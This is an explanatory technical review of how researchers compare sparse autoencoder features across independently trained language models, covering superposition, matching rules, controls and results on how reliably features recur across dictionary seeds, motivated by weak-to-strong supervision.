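# Shared and Unshared Features across Independently Trained Language Models

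## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its abilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which are learned in training rather than chosen by engineers. Two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they share a design and a training corpus, but they may still develop similar internal parts. For example, some part of each may respond to French text or to legal citations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, look for these parts by breaking a network's internal states down into a long list of simple components called features. They can then compare two models by counting the features that appear on both lists and examining what the rest do.

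Unshared features matter most when a model is more capable than the people or models supervising it. If its extra abilities depend mainly on features the supervisors lack, the supervisors may have trouble drawing out those abilities or checking what the model does with them. Whether this happens is partly an empirical question, and much of the difficulty is in measurement.

### Activations and directions

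A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

Many comparisons of transformers, the standard architecture for language models, use activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the sum of a token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes the running sum as input and adds its output to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

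The stream's coordinate axes are arbitrary. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So the 212th coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the 212th in another, and neither do two directions that happen to have the same coordinates. Anyone comparing two networks has to match features some other way, such as by checking whether they are active on the same words.

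Directions are still the natural thing to look for within a single network. In word embeddings, the vectors that early language systems assigned to words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each property of the input has a direction W₁, W₂ and so on, and the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the strengths of the properties. Single neurons are often a poor guide to these properties. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers, describes one neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

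### Superposition

A common explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that fit when they only need to be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap between these directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too.

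*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example of why interference between features can be tolerable. Two features, each independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h is read as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This works unless both features are on at once, in which case they cancel and are both read as off. With p at 1%, that happens on one input in 10,000, and the readout recovers 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99%, of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout, with no cut-off at zero, recovers at most half of the variance however rare the features are. The method therefore relies on sparsity (features are mostly off) and on a nonlinear step that filters out the interference.

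Small networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually on, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

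### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition rules out the most familiar tools for listing a layer's features. Principal component analysis, for instance, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a much longer list, called a dictionary, from a large collection of recorded activations. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it consists of two equations:

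z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is an activation vector from the language model, with d numbers. The first equation, the encoder, turns it into a vector z with F numbers, where F is usually far larger than d. Each number in z gives the strength of one dictionary entry on this input, and the function σ ensures that most of them are zero. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one entry, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of the few directions that are active, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

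L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes with too much activity, and α sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. Training uses no human labels. People add descriptions to the entries afterwards, where they can.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The older method uses ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the L1 norm for S(z), which is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in z. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) calls this soft sparsity. The number of active entries varies from input to input, and the researcher controls it only indirectly, through α. Training also biases all strengths towards zero, because shrinking the active entries lowers the penalty even if the same entries stay active.

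Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by using an activation function called TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Because the researcher picks k directly, there is no need for the penalty term that causes shrinkage. TopK dictionaries also reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones at equal sparsity. Later variants relax the fixed count. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU uses a separate learned threshold for each entry.

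Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so it is weak evidence of how many features the network has. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 32,768 entries for a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. Some entries are "dead", meaning they never switch on. The share of dead entries reached 90% in some of Gao's team's tests, but the team found countermeasures that reduced it to 7% in the largest dictionary.

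Good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the entries are the network's own features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry per input, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by filling the whole space densely with entries, but would reveal no structure. For this reason, Shi and colleagues call the entries "latents" and leave open whether they correspond to anything the model uses. Most papers that compare models still use "feature" for a dictionary entry, by which they mean a direction together with the inputs on which it is active.

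### Four things that can vary

When two dictionaries differ, the cause may be any of the following, or several at once:

- The dictionary seed, which is the random starting point of the SAE. The language model stays the same.
- The network seed, which is the random starting point of the language model itself. Sometimes the order of the training data changes with it.
- Size. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and 512 dimensions, for example, and Pythia-160M has 12 layers and 768 dimensions.
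- Architecture, meaning the design of the network, as when one compares models from different families.

A difference caused by the dictionary seed is not evidence that two models differ, because it can appear when both dictionaries are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on one network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAE's initial weights. The two dictionaries still contained substantially different features. They attribute this to the SAE's non-convex loss function, which has many local optima, so where training ends depends on where it starts. Reordering a dictionary's entries doesn't change its content, so any comparison has to pair up the entries first. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that when an entry has no match, its direction may be absent from the second dictionary, or that dictionary may represent the same region of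 activation space with a different set of directions.

This complicates every comparison between two networks, since each network needs its own dictionary. If many features of model A have no counterpart in model B, some of them would also have had no counterpart in a second dictionary of model A. Disagreement between the two models' dictionaries can therefore count as evidence that the networks differ only if it exceeds the disagreement between two dictionaries of the same network under the same settings.

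Sharing a seed can also create false agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. An earlier study had used those SAEs to match features well across neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its success likely depended on the shared seed.

Several sources of variation often change at once. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, two Meta models with the same number of layers and dimensions. The SAEs, which other people had already trained, differed in both width (65,536 entries against 32,768) and activation function. This is a reasonable way to test whether similarity survives such changes, but it is hard to say what caused any dissimilarity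 that remains.

### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that separately trained networks learn the same features predates SAEs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks and tried to align their neurons, both individually and in groups. They counted it as convergence when individual features were similar, and also when groups of features spanned similar low-dimensional spaces, even if no individual features in those groups matched.

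Olah and colleagues later gave the idea its usual name, universality, and wording: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them.) They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, that appeared in several image classifiers, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19. They also warned that two features can be correlated without being the same. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would tend to fire on the same pictures.

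Lan and colleagues state the hypothesis for language models as a claim that different models converge towards similar representations of concepts. They add a weaker version, that even if individual features differ between models, the spaces those features form have a similar shape after rotation.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The concern about supervision has its own history. Developers commonly steer language models by having people rate outputs and then reinforcing the highly rated ones, which works only as long as the people can tell good from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, asked what happens when they can't. Their experiments replaced the human with a weaker model, in three steps:

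1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, stands for everything the large model can do on the task.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

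If, for example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that just copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

In the experiments the students usually beat their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to elicitation, meaning that the strong model already has good representations of the task from its original training and the supervisor only has to draw them out.

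Later theory makes this explanation precise under strong assumptions. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove for two-layer networks that a strong model can find the right feature direction from a weak model's outputs. They assume that the strong model already has a small subspace containing that direction and that the weak model's neurons already point almost exactly along it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a weak supervisor that lacks the feature.

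### The worry, in premises

That uncovered case is the one that causes concern. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some features recur across independently trained models, and some do not.
2. A supervisor can label, or point to with examples, only the features that it shares with the model.
3. If a model is more capable than its supervisors, its extra ability might lie disproportionately in the features that it does not share with them.
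4. So supervision might fail to reach that ability.

Premise 1 is about features shared between models, whereas premises 2 and 3 are about features shared with a supervisor, who may be human. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, represents the human case as two overlapping sets, M for what the machine knows and H for what people know. A human supervisor shares only the overlap, and the worry is about M − H, which is what the machine knows and people don't. Dictionary comparisons measure which features two models share, so they are relevant to M − H only if features that other models lack also tend to be ones that people lack.

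Premise 2 needs a test for whether someone shares a feature. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes showing the person new examples and checking whether they can predict the feature's value. Its cases range from the familiar ("the machine refuses to answer") to the foreign ("superhuman chess strategy concept 37"). It also suggests that a model could teach people its concepts through examples and quizzes, which could increase the overlap between its features and theirs.

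The word "disproportionately" matters in premise 3 because every model might have some features of its own without depending on them much. The AlphaZero study lists three possible origins of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't yet have. Only the last clearly places the ability in M − H. Elhage and colleagues offer support for the premise in explaining why they deliberately avoided defining features as things people understand. They reasoned that if AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, discovered some important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first.

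The step to 4 also assumes that training on shared features doesn't elicit the unshared ones. Burns and colleagues give a reason to worry that this is true. Their models had been trained on a great deal of text showing human-level performance, which may have made human-level ability unusually easy to elicit, and superhuman knowledge might be "more latent". Yet their student models learned to correctly answer questions that their supervisors got wrong. We can't tell from accuracy scores alone whether the supervisors also had the features behind those answers.

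## How features from two dictionaries are matched

Any comparison of two dictionaries starts by pairing their entries. Researchers use several pairing rules, which need different inputs and can give different results for the same two dictionaries.

### Comparing directions

When both dictionaries come from the same layer of the same network, their directions lie in the same space. The usual measure of agreement is then the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors u and v:

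cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. This is well above chance in a space of 768 dimensions, where two random directions rarely have a cosine above 0.1 and the best of 32,768 random candidates would reach only about 0.15. In one pair from Paulo and Belrose with a similarity of 0.75, both features responded to percentage signs. In another of their pairs, with a similarity of 0.44, one feature responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks.

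One-to-one assignment gives every feature in dictionary A its own partner in dictionary B and picks the set of pairs with the highest average cosine. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this set efficiently. In support of this method, Paulo and Belrose argue that if B were a shuffled copy of A, the algorithm would recover the original pairs and show full agreement. But it returns a complete set of pairs even if the dictionaries have nothing in common, so the result means little without a threshold. Paulo and Belrose ran it twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature switches on. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports these conditions separately, so readers can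 see how many features each one removes.

Many-to-one matching pairs each feature in A with its nearest neighbour in B, even if another feature in A already has that neighbour. Gerasimov and colleagues prefer it because it requires much less computation and evaluates each feature separately. However, several features in A can match the same feature in B, so B may contain fewer distinct counterparts than there are matches.

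### A worked example

Suppose each dictionary has three features, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Many-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 (0.95), A2 also with B1 (0.80), and A3 with B3 (0.40). One-to-one assignment can use B1 only once. The best of the six possible assignments is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, whose cosines add up to 2.10. The next best gives B1 to A2 and B2 to A1, and adds up to only 1.40. The number of matched features is then:

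| Rule | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one, starting from A | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Many-to-one, starting from B | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| One-to-one | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

At a threshold of 0.7, every matching rule gives 67% shared. At 0.78, the result is either 67% or 33%, depending on the rule and, for many-to-one matching, on which dictionary one starts from. If A1 and A2 are narrower versions of B1, then dictionary B in a sense covers both, and it is reasonable to count two matches. But someone who wants to know how many distinct features the dictionaries have in common should count one. A report of the percentage shared should therefore state the matching rule and threshold.

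With real dictionaries, the choice between these two rules has mattered less than the example might suggest. Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same best cosine under either rule, and that the fraction of features shared at a threshold of 0.7 barely changed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of features that each rule matched, and the overlap (features matched under both rules, divided by features matched under at least one) was 0.978. The threshold matters more. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of stable features fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE they tested, although the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons of reproducibility between SAE types are therefore fairly robust to the threshold, but the percentages depend on it.

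Near ties are another source of error. B1 and B2 differ by only 0.05 in their similarity to A2, so errors of 0.03 in opposite directions could change A2's nearest neighbour. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) addresses this problem for a different measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of movement needed to turn one feature's distribution into another's. It proves that nearest-neighbour matching finds the right partner if the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is large enough compared with the measurement error.

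### Same direction, different inputs

Decoder cosine compares the directions of two features but not the inputs on which they are active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether this is enough to match features that have similar effects on a network's output, using vision encoders (networks that turn images into vectors). The test removes one feature's contribution from a layer, runs the rest of the network, and records how the output changes. It then does the same with the feature's Hungarian match in an SAE trained from another seed. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

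Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, so a Hungarian match is poor evidence that two features have the same effect. Li tested weak matches as well as strong ones, so the failure rate of 30% to 88% may not hold for matches above a sensible threshold.

Li also gives a formula for how far two features' contributions differ at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

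Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across all tokens (here, image patches), and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have identical directions and equal overall strength but are mostly active in different places, with ρ = 0.2, the error is 1.6, which is worse than the error of 1 from removing nothing. The formula implies that a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, however closely the activations agree. Li's cutoff for predicting a pass is an error of 0.25, so the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 admits pairs that Li's rule would always reject. On the first set of test images, the formula's predictions were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting, compared with at most 3.4% for a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines.

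*Beyond SAEs* (2026), which also studied vision models, gives more reason to trust decoder cosine. It matched features by direction and, separately, by their average activation on each of 50,000 images. Both ways of matching produced the same ranking of the dictionary-learning methods by consistency across seeds.

### Correlating activations on the same text

Decoder cosine doesn't work between two different networks, because their axes are unrelated and they may not even have the same number of dimensions. However, both networks can read the same text, and Lan and colleagues use this to pair features:

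1. Run the same text through both networks and record the strength of every feature on every token.
2. For each feature a in model A and each feature b in model B, compute the correlation of their strengths across tokens.
3. Pair each feature in A with the feature in B that has the highest correlation.

The correlation in step 2 is

corr(a, b) = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (bₜ − b̄)²]

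where aₜ and bₜ are the strengths on token t, and ā and b̄ are their averages. It is 1 if the strengths rise and fall exactly together.

Which features are matched depends on the text sample. Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would be active only about three times in that sample, so it could correlate highly with an unrelated feature by chance. Punctuation can also cause wrong matches, because a model's activations at a punctuation mark can carry information about the words before it. In an example from the paper, one model's feature might be active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because of the name, and another model's feature might be active on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!" because of the eating. Correlation could then pair a feature for names with a feature for food.

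To reduce this noise, Lan and colleagues removed features whose top activations included punctuation, spaces or padding. They also required paired features to share at least one of their top five tokens, and removed many-to-one pairs. When they compared layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, for example, 8,170 of 32,768 features remained after the token filtering and 4,796 after they removed many-to-one pairs. In their main comparisons, typically about 20% of pairs remained. Some discarded features may have had true counterparts, and some remaining pairs are only weakly correlated, so this percentage is not an estimate of how many features the models share.

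### Aligning the tokens

Correlating activations requires both models to split the text at the same points. Lan and colleagues therefore compared only models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, so "1989" may be a single token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use an algorithm that goes through both models' token sequences in parallel. It skips whitespace and special tokens, then compares the next token from each side. If the texts match, it pairs the two activations. Otherwise, it adds the next token to the side with the shorter text and compares again. For example, if one model has the single token "1989" and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the algorithm pairs the activation at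 "1989" with the one at "9". It uses the last token of each stretch because only that token comes after all the others and can carry information about the whole stretch.

The algorithm aligned 99.2% of 1,000 text samples for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. Most failures were in chat transcripts, often with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. When the algorithm can't find a match, it keeps only the part of the sample before that point. These success rates measure only text matching. The method also assumes that the last token summarizes the whole stretch, which Jiralerspong and Bricken describe as a hope. A feature active only on the first half of a split word would lose its activations there, and could look unshared for that reason alone.

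### Comparing whole groups of features

Once features are paired, one can also ask whether they relate to one another in similar ways in both models, such as whether the features for months form the same pattern. Lan and colleagues put the decoder vectors of the paired features into two matrices, X and Y, so that each row of X is paired with the same row of Y. The matrices can have different numbers of columns, so the models can differ in size. The researchers then compare X and Y using two measures that do not change if either space is rotated.

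Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first takes the singular value decomposition of each matrix (X = U S Vᵀ for X) and drops the directions with little variance. It then finds a weighted combination of X's remaining directions and one of Y's that correlate as strongly as possible across the rows, and repeats this for further combinations. The score is the average of the top correlations.

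Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses distances. For each model it computes the distance between every two features:

Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The score is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. It is high if features that are close together in one model also tend to be close together in the other.

Both measures depend on how the features are paired, because reordering the rows of one matrix changes the score. In one comparison of Pythia layers, SVCCA was 0.03 with many-to-one pairs and 0.35 without them. The score can be low even when the paired features are strongly correlated. Some sets with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of about 0.03. The score also covers only the features that survived the filters, so most features in the two dictionaries could be unmatched even if the score is 0.7.

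### Learning a map between the networks

Another option is to learn a translation from one activation space to the other, which researchers call stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train two maps between a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family:

T↑(h_A) = h_A P↑ + b↑

T↓(h_B) = h_B P↓ + b↓

Training fits the matrices P and vectors b to pairs of activations on the same tokens. It minimizes each map's prediction error, plus a penalty when mapping an activation to the other space and back doesn't return the original.

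The maps can also transfer a whole dictionary from A to B. Chen and colleagues take an activation from B, map it down to A, apply A's SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a new SAE on B, in which each decoder vector d from A becomes dP↑. This gives every feature of A a predicted counterpart in B, and one can check whether the two behave alike.

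One way to check whether two models share a feature is steering, which means adding the feature's direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken map a feature's direction from one model to the other with a learned linear map, steer each model with its own version, and have a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. They treat a low rating as evidence that only one model has the feature, but a poor map could also produce a low rating.

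Stitching can fail to match some features of a larger model, which matters when identifying unshared features. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so a dictionary transferred from it covers at most a 512-dimensional part of Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional space. It can't contain a proper counterpart of a feature outside that part. Chen and colleagues also found that a stitched model performed no better than the weaker of the two models it combined. When they fed activations from the middle of GPT-2 small into the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 3.07 and well above GPT-2 medium's 2.77.

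Work on classifiers suggests that stitching can also find too much similarity. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that each layer of one network was compatible with every layer of another up to the corresponding depth, not just with one or two nearby layers as expected. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes stitched networks that succeed by using information neither original network had learned to use. This may be less of a problem for Chen and colleagues, who trained their maps to reproduce activations rather than to do well on a task. Even so, a successful stitch is weak evidence that two particular features are the same.

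### Controls

Similarity scores need a baseline because some are well above zero even for unrelated features. The simplest baseline is the score for the same features after their pairs are shuffled at random. Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs 1,000 times for groups of features on a common topic. For 24 pairs of emotion features in the two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 with the real pairs and averaged 0.15 with shuffled ones. For 228 pairs of time features, the figures were 0.59 and 0.05. Small groups have higher baselines because there are fewer rows to fit, so raw scores for groups of different sizes aren't comparable. Some groups did not score significantly above their baseline. For 21 pairs of country features in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, with a p-value of 0.07. In Li's ablation test, no shuffled pairs passed.

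Beating random pairing shows only that the pairing contains some information. The features may still reflect nothing the network learned, since an SAE will find some structure in almost any activations. To test this, researchers train SAEs on networks with random weights.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared features from trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some random versions replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and another was the model before training. A language model wrote a label for each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. For the largest model, labels for the random networks scored about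 as well as labels for the trained one, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received. Its features tended to be active on one or a few specific tokens, which made them easy to label. Later layers of the trained networks had features that were active on a wider range of tokens. So good labels aren't evidence that a network learned the features, and matching labels aren't enough to show that two features are the same.

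Recurrence across dictionary seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with many seeds on GPT-2 and on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The trained network had a large set of stable features over a wide range of cosine thresholds. In the random network, the stable share was much smaller and most features were unstable, although many of their labels still scored well.

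Lan and colleagues ran a similar control for matching across networks, comparing SAEs from a trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a randomized copy. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only about 1% of feature pairs survived the filters. The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because these SAEs were trained on relatively little data, and even between trained networks, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived with SAEs of this quality. The low similarity scores are better evidence that matches between trained networks reflect more than the statistics of the text.

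## How much recurs when only the dictionary's seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 131,000 entries, on the same feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B (a feedforward layer processes each token separately). The SAEs had different dictionary seeds, and about 30% of their features matched. A 30% overlap between the dictionaries of two different networks is therefore not enough to show that the networks differ.

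Most of the experiments used the smaller Pythia-160M. Two dictionaries with 32,768 entries, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42% of their features. The pairs fell into two clusters. The average cosine was 0.72 when matching by encoder and by decoder produced the same partner for a feature, and 0.33 when the partners differed. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, reported 53% for the same layer, width and matching rule, so the 42% may not be accurate to within ten points.

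Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Features with a match in all eight were often among the most active, and the rarest features tended to have no match. But rarity can't fully explain the missing matches, because many unmatched features were active more often than the features with a match in all eight.

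### Width, sparsity and type of SAE

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings one at a time. On Pythia-160M, overlap fell as the dictionary got wider and as k, the number of active entries, increased, but rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, which fits with earlier studies that found over 90% overlap on GPT-2 using smaller ReLU dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK dictionaries may overlap less because the TopK cut-off is abrupt, so a tiny change in an activation can replace one active entry with another. This may give training more places to get stuck.

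Their results also suggest that larger models have less overlap, but the Llama dictionary was four times as wide as the main Pythia one, so model size may not be the cause. We don't know how far the trend with width continues, either. The largest dictionaries in use have millions of entries, but according to EleutherAI, matching two dictionaries of 131,000 entries took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory, which kept the researchers from testing larger ones.

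### A reappearance probability for each feature

Comparing two dictionaries shows whether a feature recurred once, but not how reliably it recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this by training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 entries, of which 64 were active at a time, and each saw the same billion tokens in the same order. The researchers chose one SAE as the anchor and gave each of its features i the score

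p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where N is the number of other SAEs (95) and Xᵢ is how many of them contain at least one feature with a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more to feature i. If the seeds are independent, Xᵢ follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of p̂ᵢ is at most about 5 percentage points. The researchers call a feature stable if its score is at least 0.95, which means a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs. They call it unstable if the score is at most 0.05, or no more than four matches.

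The average score was about 0.75, but few features were close to that average. The distribution had a large peak near 1 and a small one near 0, with 52.2% of features stable and 9.8% unstable. Changing the type of SAE changed these percentages considerably:

| SAE type | Active entries | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU + L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU + L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
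| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.)

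ReLU dictionaries had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less accurately. Even with 91 active entries, they explained slightly less variance than TopK with 32. TopK dictionaries with more active entries reconstructed activations better but were less stable. This trade-off varied by dictionary type. JumpReLU with 93 active entries explained as much variance as TopK with 80 but had about a third as many unstable features.

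Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK dictionaries on other layers and models. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. Li found a similar trend in DINOv2, a vision model, where the share of matched pairs that passed the ablation test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

The effect of width was less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Quadrupling the width to 65,536 entries lowered the stable share at all three layers tested in Gemma-2 2B, for example from 68.1% to 50.9% at layer 18. Quadrupling also raised the unstable share from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but cut it from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

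At every width, each Gemma layer had a higher stable share than any GPT-2 layer, although Gemma has about 20 times as many parameters. This may be partly because Gemma's activations have three times as many dimensions, so a dictionary of a given width is smaller relative to the space it has to cover. Small differences in these results mean little, because the same layer and width can give different figures in different comparisons. For GPT-2 layer 7 with 16,384 entries, the stable share was 44.7% and the unstable share 8.0% in the comparison across layers, but 52.2% and 9.8% in the comparison of SAE types.

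### Does more training fix it?

Longer training makes more features recur, but the gains shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length of their main setup from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. It was 9.8% in the main experiment, which used one billion tokens, so ten times as much training lowered it by less than two percentage points. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

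*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, shows that a dictionary can reconstruct well long before its features settle. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features that had a match in the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule:

| Model and SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M | 50M |
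|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction barely changed in comparison. One measure is how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's output replaces the real activations, with 1 meaning full recovery. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the 5-million-token SAEs scored 0.007 below the reference on average, and the 50-million-token ones 0.002 below. So good reconstruction isn't evidence that a dictionary's features would recur in another run.

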